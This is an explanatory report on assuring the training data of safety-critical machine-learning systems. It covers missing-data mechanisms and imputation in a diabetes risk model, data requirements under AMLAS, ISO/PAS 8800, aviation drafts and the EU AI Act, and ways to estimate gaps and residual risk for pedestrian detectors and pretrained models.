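Statisticians divide missing values into three kinds, according to what makes a value more likely to be missing. The standard names are confusing, because "missing at random" does not mean that values are missing purely by chance.

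| Standard name | What the chance of a blank depends on | Example for BMI |
|---|---|---|
| Missing completely at random | Nothing about the patient | The clinic's scales broke for a week |
| Missing at random | Other values in the record | Staff weigh older patients less often, and the record includes age |
| Missing not at random | The missing value itself, even after allowing for the rest of the record | Heavier patients decline to be weighed |

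Let R = 1 if a value is missing, let O be the recorded data, and let M be the missing value. The probability that the value is missing, P(R = 1 | O, M), equals P(R = 1) in the first case and P(R = 1 | O) in the second. In the third case, it depends on M even when O is known.

Imputation can work well when other recorded data explain why values are missing. If staff weigh fewer older patients, the older patients they did weigh are a reasonable guide to the rest. Imputation is much riskier when a value's absence depends on the value itself, because patients with a recorded value then differ in that value from patients without one. A clinic cannot tell from the recorded data alone which situation applies, but it could find out by contacting a few hundred patients with no recorded BMI and weighing them.

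A blank can also be informative. The team's clinical expert pointed out that a patient may have missed an appointment because of another illness. According to the slides, a blank might also just reflect poor record keeping.

Developers could add a yes-or-no feature for "BMI missing" and let the model learn what a missing value implies. But this may differ between clinics, and it changes if a clinic starts to weigh everyone. Ryan Conmy and colleagues thought the reasons for missing values would be difficult to infer without guidance and would make the model's outputs more uncertain. They left the matter for clinicians and patients to discuss.

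A developer who tests an imputation method by deleting values at random will probably overestimate how well it fills real gaps like these. Toye (2025), in *Benchmarking Missing Data Imputation Methods for Time Series Using Real-World Test Cases*, found that imputation was significantly more accurate when values were missing completely at random than in the other two cases, even though many of the methods were designed for those cases.

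Digitale (2025) found that the amount of missing data affected clinical predictions more than the reason it was missing. This is compatible with Toye's result, because Toye measured the accuracy of the filled-in values, while Digitale measured the performance of the models that used them. The Bradford data raise concerns on both counts.

The harm may also be greater for some groups of patients than others. In a study described by Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, researchers removed different amounts of data from real health records to imitate poor access to care. The gaps worsened predictions more for Black patients than for white patients, including predictions of hypertension and diabetes.

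### How filling a gap can hide a patient

The simplest method, mean imputation, replaces every blank with the average of the recorded values. Suppose ten patients have these true BMIs:

24, 26, 27, 28, 30, 31, 33, 38, 41, 42

The patients with BMIs of 38 and 42 declined to be weighed. The mean of the eight recorded values is 30, so the program enters 30 in both blanks. Suppose also that a simple model rates anyone with a BMI of 35 or more as high-risk.

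| True BMI | BMI after imputation | Correct rating | Model's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | 30 | High risk | Low risk |
| 41 | 41 | High risk | High risk |
| 42 | 30 | High risk | Low risk |

Two of the three high-risk patients have disappeared. Nothing in the completed table looks wrong, because 30 is a perfectly ordinary BMI.

The same method can cause the opposite error if developers use it on training data. Suppose only the three heaviest patients develop hypertension. The completed training data then contain three patients with a BMI of 30, two of whom develop hypertension. A model could learn that a BMI of 30 is more dangerous than 31 or 33, and raise false alarms about patients of average weight.

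Bagged-tree imputation should do better. Like a random forest, it predicts BMI from the other features by averaging the estimates of many trees. From the two patients' cholesterol and blood sugar, the trees might estimate BMIs of 36 and 34, so the model would find one of the hidden patients but still miss the other. Both estimates would be too low because the trees were trained only on people who agreed to be weighed, few of whom were very heavy.

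The trees also need a record's other values to estimate its BMI. If each of 20 features were missing half the time, independently of the others, only about one record in a million would be complete, and a data set of 42,000 rows would probably contain none. In real records, missing values tend to occur together, because laboratories often run several tests on one blood sample. Even so, the program would have to estimate many BMIs from records in which other values were missing or had themselves been estimated.

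Blanks also occur when the model is in use. Ryan Conmy and colleagues suggest analysing the data behind individual predictions in a similar way, for example when an important feature is absent from the patient's record. Unlike the developers, the clinician has the patient in the room, so a message such as "BMI missing: please weigh the patient" would be safer than an estimate that nobody notices.

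### What the study could not find

Ranking the features kept the analysis manageable, but a feature that never varies in the data ranks last, as "day or night" does for a set of daytime images. Before the ranking, the team had also discarded features that clinics seldom record, which could have included a test that doctors order only for a few seriously ill patients.

The "no" row shows that guide words can partly make up for this. The analysts knew that some ethnic groups have a higher risk of hypertension, so they could ask about a group that the data might lack. They could also have listed known causes of high blood pressure, such as kidney disease and steroid tablets, and checked the records for them, which requires medical knowledge but no trained model.

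The ranking is also only as good as the model behind it. Ozturk, Lawton and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Progression of Type 2 Diabetes Using Primary Care Data*, describe a version of the model that filled blanks with column means. They report its accuracy along with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (accuracy − chance accuracy) / (1 − chance accuracy)

The random forest was 95.04 percent accurate but had a kappa of 0, which is no better than chance (a kappa of 1 is perfect). A model would get this result if 95.04 percent of patients belonged to one class and it assigned every patient to that class.

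The paper does not give the number of missed patients, but the two measures together allow an estimate. The last two columns assume 10,000 test patients, with 496 in the smaller class. They also assume that the smaller class is the high-risk one, which seems likely.

| Model | Accuracy | Kappa | High-risk patients found, out of 496 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 95.04% | 0.0000 | 0 | 0 |
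| Naive Bayes | 86.67% | 0.1296 | About 160 | About 990 |
| Ensemble | 95.25% | 0.2183 | About 70 | About 50 |

On these assumptions, the ensemble misses about 85 percent of the high-risk patients. Naive Bayes, a simple statistical method with the lowest accuracy, finds more than twice as many of these patients as the ensemble but raises about twenty times as many false alarms. Which is safer depends on how harmful it is to miss a patient compared with treating one unnecessarily, and neither accuracy nor kappa takes this into account.

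The later version with bagged-tree imputation may perform better, but the hazard study gives no accuracy figures for it. BMI ranked first in both versions, which is some reassurance about the feature ranking.

The labels should be analysed separately. Ozturk and colleagues counted patients as high-risk if their average blood pressure over seven days was above 140/90. Doctors commonly diagnose hypertension at that level, so the label may identify people who already have it rather than people who will develop it. A patient whose tablets keep their blood pressure at 130/80 would count as low-risk. Applying the guide word "reverse", which the team interpreted as an opposite diagnosis, could have exposed this problem, but the published extract has no row for it.

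The study also did not measure whether its mitigations reduced harm. All six rows rely on the discussion with the patient, so a rushed appointment would weaken every one of them. Four rows include an expert review of the database by hand, which the team admits would be difficult with so many records. Four include showing the clinician similar patients, but the developers would first have to disguise those patients' identities, which might remove the details that make the comparison useful.

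Some of this would be fairly easy to test. Researchers could take patients with a known BMI, delete the values mainly for the heaviest, and count how many high-risk patients the model misses with each imputation method. They could then show clinicians the resulting wrong predictions, with and without the similar patients, and count how many the clinicians correct.

The University of York's *Researchers to use AI to improve diabetes care for Bradford patients* (2024) credits the project's work on bias with helping to lower the risk of incorrect diagnosis. The hazard study has no before-and-after comparison to support this.

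### From hypertension to heart attacks

The doctoral thesis *Assuring AI Safety for Managing Risk of Myocardial Infarction* (Ozturk, 2025) continued the work with a model that classifies diabetes patients by whether they have had a heart attack. It uses records of 69,075 patients from the same database, 6,908 of whom had a recorded heart attack. The numeric features are much more complete than in the earlier study, with about 8 to 10 percent of values missing from each.

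Ozturk uses SHARD (Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design) to trace the two hazards back to ten causes, five for each. Each cause leads to a safety requirement. For example, to prevent data leakage, developers must divide the data into training and test sets before any processing that could carry information from one to the other. If they first filled in missing values with an average over all the patients, the test patients would influence the training data.

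This makes the link from data to harm clearer than the 2023 table does, but it is less useful for finding specific gaps. Both hazards come from the same guide word, "incorrect", and the analysis does not examine features one at a time.

Ozturk's table lists improper imputation only as a cause of false positives. The ten-patient example shows that it can just as easily cause false negatives, when it gives a high-risk patient an average value. In the thesis's own example, an imputed low cholesterol value raises a patient's predicted risk, although a low value would normally reduce it. An analyst who relied on the table could fail to test for false negatives, which are the deadlier error.

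The summary statistics also show how hard it is to spot plausible but wrong values. The patients' average blood pressure is about 116/93. Each number is possible, so checking each field separately would find no problem. However, the gap between them is 23, when around 40 is typical for adults. There may be a good explanation, but an analyst should ask for it before anyone trains a model on these values.

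Ozturk also lists an August 2025 paper, *Does Not Impute!*, about how missing data affect the performance and ethics of a diabetes predictor. Its team, which overlapped with the earlier one, had moved from recommending a better imputation method to studying the effects of missing data directly.

### Guidance on gaps in health data

The most detailed recent guidance on such gaps is STANDING Together, a set of 29 recommendations for health data used in AI, to which more than 350 people from 58 countries contributed. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) addresses 18 of them to people who compile data sets and 11 to people who use them. Several apply directly to the Bradford records.

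| What the guidance asks for | What it would mean for the Bradford data |
|---|---|
| Known missing groups, and the reasons | Establish whether a group is absent because few members live in Bradford or because they do not reach a clinic |
| The amount and causes of missing data, and differences between groups | Report blank BMIs by clinic, age and ethnic group |
| A description of all changes to the data, ideally with the originals | Keep the blanks alongside the imputed values |
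| How people or software produced the labels, and any likely bias | Explain the 140/90 rule and how it treats patients on medication |
| Performance for each group at risk | Report missed patients by group, and explain where the data are too sparse to tell |

Users of the data must also state the clinical implications of any uncertain or uneven performance, report them as risks, and plan how to monitor and reduce them. This is close to hazard analysis, but the guidance has no procedure for tracing a particular gap to a particular injury. Guide words could help with that. The guidance can also help hazard analysts, because it calls for facts they need and often cannot get, such as why values are missing.

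It has no legal force of its own. Laws and Cockburn (2025), in *Data Fit for Health Equity*, report that the British and Australian medical device regulators have acknowledged it, but developers still lack tools for applying it. They also warn that adopting it in full could be expensive for health systems already short of money.

One of the easier recommendations to follow is to report how many patients have an attribute recorded as "unknown" or "other", and to explain why. In Ozturk's data, 17.5 percent of patients, about 12,100 people, have their ethnicity recorded as "other". A group could be absent from the records without noticeably changing that figure, and a model could fail most members of a small group and no one could measure it. Where the original records contain more detail, splitting up the category would take far less work than collecting new data.

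## Using the analysis in a safety argument

After engineers have dealt with the gaps they found, an assurer must still decide whether the data are good enough. Developers make their case in a safety argument, which sets out a claim, the reasons for it and the evidence for each reason, so that a sceptical reader can look for the weakest point.

### A four-step argument

For the pedestrian detector, the claim might be that the training data set is sufficient for the detector to meet its safety requirements wherever the car may brake by itself. Four steps support this claim.

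| Step | Evidence | Strongest doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Analysts searched systematically for the attributes that matter | The guide words and parameters they used, and every combination they considered, including the rejected ones | Nobody can show that the list is complete |
| 2. They traced each attribute to a hazard, or explained why it leads to none | The failure table, with severities from the functional hazard assessment, and retraining experiments for the worst rows | The effect on the model is often a prediction that nobody has tested |
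| 3. Developers checked the data against the list | Counts of different people and roads, and label checks within each critical group | The data can meet the plan and still be too sparse for the model to learn from |
| 4. Engineers treated the remaining gaps, or someone with authority accepted them | A test of each treatment, and signed reasons for each acceptance | Several treatments may rely on the same false assumption |

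If nobody listed wheelchair users, the safety argument fails for them even if the other three steps are faultless. The evidence should therefore include the rejected combinations and the reasons for rejecting them. An assurer can't repeat months of workshops, but can check the reasons for rejecting twenty of the combinations.

One objection to using a ranking of the model's most influential inputs for the second step is that a ranking contains no path from cause to effect, however well it is computed (Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues, *Output Type Before Quality*, 2026). In one failure of a driving model, the real cause was altered brightness, which the popular ranking method SHAP placed eighth.

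Analysts can also stop tracing too early. Under ISO 26262, engineers may rate a component as non-critical, partly because a driver can step in. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* examines a hands-off driving function with that rating. If its perception software wrongly classifies a road as suitable, the driver may let go of the wheel when the car still needs steering. A top-down analysis traced this hazard to a possible learning problem. An analyst who skipped components rated non-critical would have missed that problem.

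Good data make it possible to train a model that meets its safety requirements, but they don't guarantee that the finished model will meet them. The developers need a separate argument, based on tests, to show that it does.

### The data stage of AMLAS

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out the University of York's method for building such arguments. The method has six stages: scoping, safety requirements, data management, model learning, verification and deployment. In the data management stage, developers have to write at least four kinds of requirement.

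| Kind | What it specifies | Example from the guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | How closely the data must match the intended use | Images come from a camera position like the one on the real vehicle |
| Completeness | Which conditions the data must cover | Images show sunlight, cloud, rural roads with headlights, and urban street lighting |
| Accuracy | How correct the data and labels must be | Annotators record a pedestrian's position as the edge of the body nearest the road |
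| Balance | How the samples must be distributed | A kidney-failure model needed a requirement on sex, because 93.6 percent of its training data came from men |

The developers then explain, in a justification report, why data that meet these requirements would make a safe model possible. They collect the data, log their decisions, and check the result. The AMLAS argument has the same two parts: the requirements are sufficient, and the data meet them.

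AMLAS formally introduces hazard analysis before the data stage, when the system's safety assessment supplies the first requirements. Developers must later analyse the model's outputs for new ways to fail and report them to the system's engineers. Hawkins and colleagues suggest expert review and statistical analysis for the justification report, but do not name hazard analysis.

The report is still the natural place for it. The completeness example lists four lighting conditions but gives no reason for choosing those four. An analyst who applied "more" to the intensity of the light would probably add low sun. In the accuracy example, the analyst might notice that the nearest edge of a wheelchair user is often a footrest, so measuring from the body, as instructed, would make the recorded distance to the car too large.

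A hazard analysis can also justify gaps that developers cannot close. Hawkins and colleagues describe a system that recognises 43 kinds of road sign at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather and at eight levels of occlusion. That makes 43 × 7 × 7 × 8 = 16,856 combinations. The data might lack one of these, such as a half-hidden 40 mph sign in light rain early in the morning. They concede that covering every combination is impossible for most practical systems, so developers should show which combinations are missing and why this is not a problem.

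The reason for tolerating a gap in the training data has to come from the hazard analysis. Misreading a 40 mph sign as 30 slows the car down, while misreading it as 70 may speed it up. Developers could therefore tolerate a gap that leads only to the first error more easily than one that leads to the second.

AMLAS also calls for a separate set of verification data, collected by people who try to make the model fail. The developers must not see the details of this data, because they could then fix only the failures it reveals and leave similar ones untouched. This separation is weaker if both teams work from the same hazard table, so the verification team should draw up its own before reading the developers' table.

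### ISO/PAS 8800 and its data lifecycle

The main document for road vehicles is ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which ISO can publish faster than a full international standard.

Its lifecycle for a data set begins with safety requirements, design and implementation. Developers then verify that the data meet the requirements and validate that they suit the intended use. A data set can pass verification and fail validation if the requirements are insufficient. The last phase is maintenance, in which developers update the data as roads, vehicles and the model change.

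The specification lists nine safety properties of a data set: accuracy, completeness, correctness, independence, integrity, representativeness, temporality, traceability and verifiability. According to Abbaspour and colleagues, completeness covers filled-in fields as well as the full range of inputs, safety-critical scenarios and plausible disturbances of the data. Independence means that information does not leak between data sets.

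Abbaspour and colleagues report that the specification recommends a safety analysis of the data requirements, the design and the implementation. They match four methods to these phases:

| Phase | Suggested methods | What an analyst could find for the pedestrian detector |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | HAZOP, STPA | Nobody asked for wheelchair users at night |
| Design | HAZOP, STPA, fault trees, FMEA | All the planned night routes have street lights |
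| Implementation | Fault trees, FMEA | Annotators left out people who were hard to see |

The examples in the last column are invented, but they show why one analysis is not enough. Even if the requirement is sound and the routes are well chosen, annotators could still fail to draw boxes around the critical people.

Priyadershi and colleagues read the specification as more than a recommendation. By their account, clauses 13.3.1 to 13.3.3 require a safety analysis that identifies errors, faults and insufficiencies in the AI system, and clause 11.1 covers insufficiencies in data sets. They take clause 11.1 to include a duty to find dangerous conditions that the data underrepresent, and acknowledge that this is their interpretation. A developer who wants to comply under either reading would analyse the data.

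The worked case by Abbaspour and colleagues shows how to trace a requirement to its source more convincingly than how to derive one from an accident. It starts from the finished requirements described earlier, such as the 10,000 annotated images, and reviewers then check where those requirements came from. Its one hazard, a pedestrian hidden by strong shadows, came from "error guessing", in which experts use their experience to predict failures.

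The review of public driving datasets found that KITTI, nuScenes and the Waymo Open Dataset all explicitly address integrity, correctness, traceability and verifiability, but only partly address completeness and representativeness. A team that builds on them gets decent records but still has to make its own case that the data cover the conditions its car will meet.

In *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) describe the safety process for BMW's first Level 3 system, which lets drivers take their eyes off the road. They argue that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes someone has already derived performance targets for the AI component from the acceptable risk for the whole car, and that existing standards do not explain how to do this at Level 3. Without such a target, an analyst can show that failing to detect wheelchair users is deadly, but not what failure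 rate is acceptable.

### Aviation's draft standard and EASA's proposal

Aviation's rules are less settled. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE planned to publish their joint standard, ARP6983 / ED-324, in June 2026. SAE's first ballot had produced about 1,800 comments. The target has since moved to the end of 2026, and EUROCAE plans to publish a supporting report and a report on use cases in June 2027.

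Although the draft requires a functional hazard assessment of the system, its requirements for data come mainly from the operating conditions. de Cacqueray, Ribas de Amaral and Capdevila Llompart, in *Overview of Initiatives Suitable for Learning Assurance of AI-Based Military Products*, follow this process for a hypothetical camera system that helps a tanker aircraft find the aircraft it is refuelling. The part about lighting runs as follows:

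1. **System requirement.** The component must work under clear and cloudy skies.
2. **Component requirement.** It must work on cloudy mornings, sunny mornings, cloudy afternoons and sunny afternoons.
3. **Data requirements.** Each of these four conditions must make up 25 percent of the main data sets, and each image must carry a record of its lighting condition, which developers determine from the image's average brightness.

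An assurer can follow every link, but two problems remain. The system requirement does not exclude night, but the component requirement omits it without explanation. If tankers will refuel at night, the data have a serious gap. Otherwise, the system requirement should exclude night. Applying a guide word such as "no" to sunlight would have raised the question.

The other problem is that lighting records based on average brightness could easily be incorrect. Average brightness cannot distinguish a sunny morning from a sunny afternoon. It may not even distinguish sun from cloud, because the aircraft must operate over both sea and desert, and pale sand under cloud could look brighter than dark water in sunshine. The data set could therefore pass its 25 percent check even if many of its lighting records were wrong.

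Neither problem would be catastrophic in this example, because de Cacqueray and colleagues assume that a failure has minor consequences at worst. But both problems show how a process can trace data to operating conditions without assessing what happens when a condition is missing or wrong.

EASA's rules are at an earlier stage than the industry standard. The agency published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, and the public comment period closed in March 2026. Ryan reports that a second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation. On 3 June 2026, EASA released a third version of its technical guidance for comment. EASA expects controls on how developers select and label data and on whether the data are representative, and a clear link between the evidence and the aviation safety assessment. A data hazard analysis would be one way to make that link,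 but EASA does not call for one by name in its description.

### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act makes data quality a legal requirement for systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 10, training, validation and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. Developers must examine the data for biases that could affect people's health and safety. They must also identify any gaps that prevent compliance with the Act and work out how to address them.

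This last duty differs from hazard analysis because it defines a gap by its effect on compliance instead of its effect on people. Article 9 separately requires developers to identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Neither article requires developers to trace a missing attribute to an injury. A developer could therefore keep a risk register and a data report that never refer to each other, but a failure table would connect the two.

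Article 10 does not apply directly to aircraft and cars. The Act instead changes their existing safety laws so that future rules must take the Act's requirements into account. EASA presents its 2025 proposal as a response to the part of the Act that contains Article 10.

The Act originally set August 2026 as the date for many high-risk duties, but the timetable has since changed. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these duties to December 2027 at the latest, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the EU Council gave final approval to a set of changes in June 2026. Some new rules apply from 2 December 2026, according to *Europe's AI Rules Are Changing Again* (2026), a post by the EU research project THEMIS 5.0. Developers should take their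 deadlines from the adopted text, because it may not have kept all the proposed dates.

| Document | Status in early December 2026 | Hazard analysis | Duties on data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMLAS | Guidance since 2021 | Required for the system and the model's outputs | Four kinds of requirement, with a justification |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published in December 2024 | Required for the AI system, and at least recommended for the data | Nine safety properties |
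| ARP6983 / ED-324 | Draft | Required for the system | Requirements derived from operating conditions |
| EASA's NPA 2025-07 | Proposal, after public comment | Evidence must link to the safety assessment | Controls on selection, labelling and representativeness |
| AI Act, Article 10 | Law, with a revised timetable | None for data, though Article 9 requires risk management | Relevant, representative data, with gaps identified |

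Only ISO/PAS 8800 comes close to requiring a hazard analysis of the data themselves. Under the others, a developer can do one voluntarily and use it to explain why the data are adequate.

### No list of attributes is complete

The first doubt in the four-step argument is the most serious. A street scene has more attributes than anyone can list, and no procedure can establish that the unlisted ones are all irrelevant. Hawkins and colleagues describe a "semantic gap" between what people intend a component to do and what they manage to write down. Werling and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about testing, that engineers can improve a detector but can never be certain it will work under every new combination of conditions.

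Hazard analyses of conventional systems can also omit cases that nobody thought of, and regulators accept them. Coverage statistics do not solve this problem, since they also need a list of cases. But the problem is worse for a learned component, because a reviewer who thinks of a forgotten case cannot read the weights to find out how the model would handle it.

One reply is to use **independent analysts**. If two teams work separately, their overlap gives a rough estimate of what both have missed. Biologists estimate the size of animal populations in this way:

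estimated total = (found by team A × found by team B) / found by both

The formula assumes that every deviation is equally easy to find. Suppose there are 100 dangerous deviations. Each team has a 90 percent chance of finding each of the 60 obvious ones, and a 10 percent chance of finding each of the 40 obscure ones. On average, each team finds 58, with 49 in common, so together they find 67. The formula estimates the total as 58 × 58 / 49, or about 69. The teams would conclude that they had missed two deviations, when they had missed 33.

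A second team is still worthwhile, because it finds nine deviations that the first one missed. Its members should be people with a different background, such as wheelchair users or ambulance drivers, so that different things seem obvious to them. Agreement between similar teams is poor evidence that the analysis is complete.

Field monitoring can reveal conditions that no analyst imagined. Abbaspour and colleagues mention that Waymo uses a model to flag poor driving in more than 100 million miles of autonomous driving. A condition that occurs once in ten million miles would have occurred about ten times over that distance. But a real person may have been in front of the car each time, so monitoring is better suited to gaps that cause near misses than to gaps that cause a death at the first encounter.

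After a failure, engineers must also work out which condition caused it. Priyadershi and colleagues trained a program to identify the disturbance behind a driving model's behaviour from downstream signals. It was right about 30 percent of the time, no better than always guessing the most common disturbance. Cars should record the light, the weather and the raw images around an incident, because engineers may not be able to reconstruct the cause from the model's behaviour.

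A third reply is to state the **residual risk** as a number, which is possible without a complete list. If engineers test a detector on encounters drawn at random from real traffic, the result reflects listed and unlisted conditions alike. The difficulty is the amount of testing. Werling and colleagues give an example with three sensors, in which the car brakes if at least two of them detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss zero, one and two pedestrians. After an allowance for the limited number of tests, the estimated miss rates are 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least two sensors miss the same person is about

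(1 × 2 + 1 × 3 + 2 × 3) / 1002² ≈ 0.000011

or 1.1 in 100,000. Tests of the whole car would need about 100,000 successful stops to support the same figure, so testing the sensors separately cuts the work by a factor of 100.

The saving depends on the sensors failing independently, which they may not do if their training data share a gap. Suppose one encounter in 10,000 involves a kind of pedestrian absent from the training data of all three sensors, and all three miss that person. The true failure rate is then at least 10 in 100,000, about nine times the estimate. A test of 1,000 encounters has a 90 percent chance of including no such person. The calculation therefore needs a hazard analysis that looks for shared gaps in the sensors' training data.

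Limits on use reduce the number of missing or incorrect attributes that matter. BMW's system works only in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h, which removes most pedestrians, junctions and high-speed collisions from the analysis, but it must still cover someone on foot beside a broken-down car. If a learned component checks whether the car is within its limits, as in the hands-off driving function, that component needs its own data analysis. A speed limit enforced by ordinary software is much easier to trust than a learned check.

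Even with these replies, developers should claim something more modest than that the analysts found every relevant attribute. They can defend three points, each of which an assurer can check: the analysts followed a stated procedure, every severe gap they found has a treatment or a signed acceptance, and tests on representative traffic put an upper limit on the failures that remain.

### Models pretrained on data that nobody can inspect

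All four steps depend on the developers knowing what is in their data. A team that fine-tunes a large pretrained model knows only its own images. The pretraining data may be secret, or too large for anyone to review attribute by attribute.

The first two steps still work, because analysts can apply guide words to the street and the camera without seeing any data. They can conclude that the car will meet wheelchair users at night and that failing to detect one could be fatal. The third step can't be completed, because the developers can count wheelchair users only in their own images and have to enter "unknown" in the table for the pretraining data.

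Existing methods offer limited help. AMLAS lets developers reuse data if they state their assumptions and explain why the data suit the new purpose, but this is hard to do when they have never seen the data. The first issue of the aviation standard covers only supervised learning, so it probably excludes models trained on unlabelled data.

The AI Act is unclear on this point. One vendor, Standard Intelligence, argues in a compliance guide that a company building on someone else's general-purpose model cannot meet Article 10 for the pretraining data, because it cannot inspect, audit or reproduce them. A developer might reply that Article 10 concerns the data used to build the high-risk system, which would be the fine-tuning and test data. The Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, but a list of sources would not show how many people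 in wheelchairs appear after dark in the training data.

Testing the finished model against every severe row of the hazard table is more practical than reviewing a billion images. For each row, the team collects new examples and measures how many the model misses. If the model finds all of 300 randomly chosen wheelchair users at night, the team can be 95 percent confident that it misses fewer than about 1 percent of them. Forty severe rows would need 12,000 examples, which is a lot of work but far less than reviewing every image.

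Test images from the internet are risky because the model may have been trained on them. Abbaspour and colleagues mention methods that try to detect whether a model was trained on particular samples. A simpler precaution is to record new images after training has finished and keep them offline.

Developers can test a model under conditions that software can imitate by altering existing recordings. Priyadershi and colleagues applied seven disturbances, including fog, rain and changes in brightness, to 1,996 real driving clips and gave them to a model that combines vision, language and driving. Motion blur changed the model's stated action in 10.1 percent of cases, and changes in brightness did so in 21.0 percent. An analyst could use such results to decide which conditions to test on real roads first. The results do not show whether a changed action was dangerous, or whether the pretraining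 data lacked a condition, since a model may be sensitive to a condition that appears many times in that data.

Testing also cannot fully replace knowledge of the data. If developers know that their training images include wheelchair users on many kinds of road, they have some reason to expect good results on a road they did not test. With unknown data, they have only the test results, and they might not notice that the model relies on a shortcut, such as the presence of street lights, if every test road had them. That may be acceptable for a driver's warning light, but the argument for a driverless car would be much stronger if the developers restricted the car to conditions they had tested heavily, or gave the final decision to brake to a second system trained on data they can inspect.
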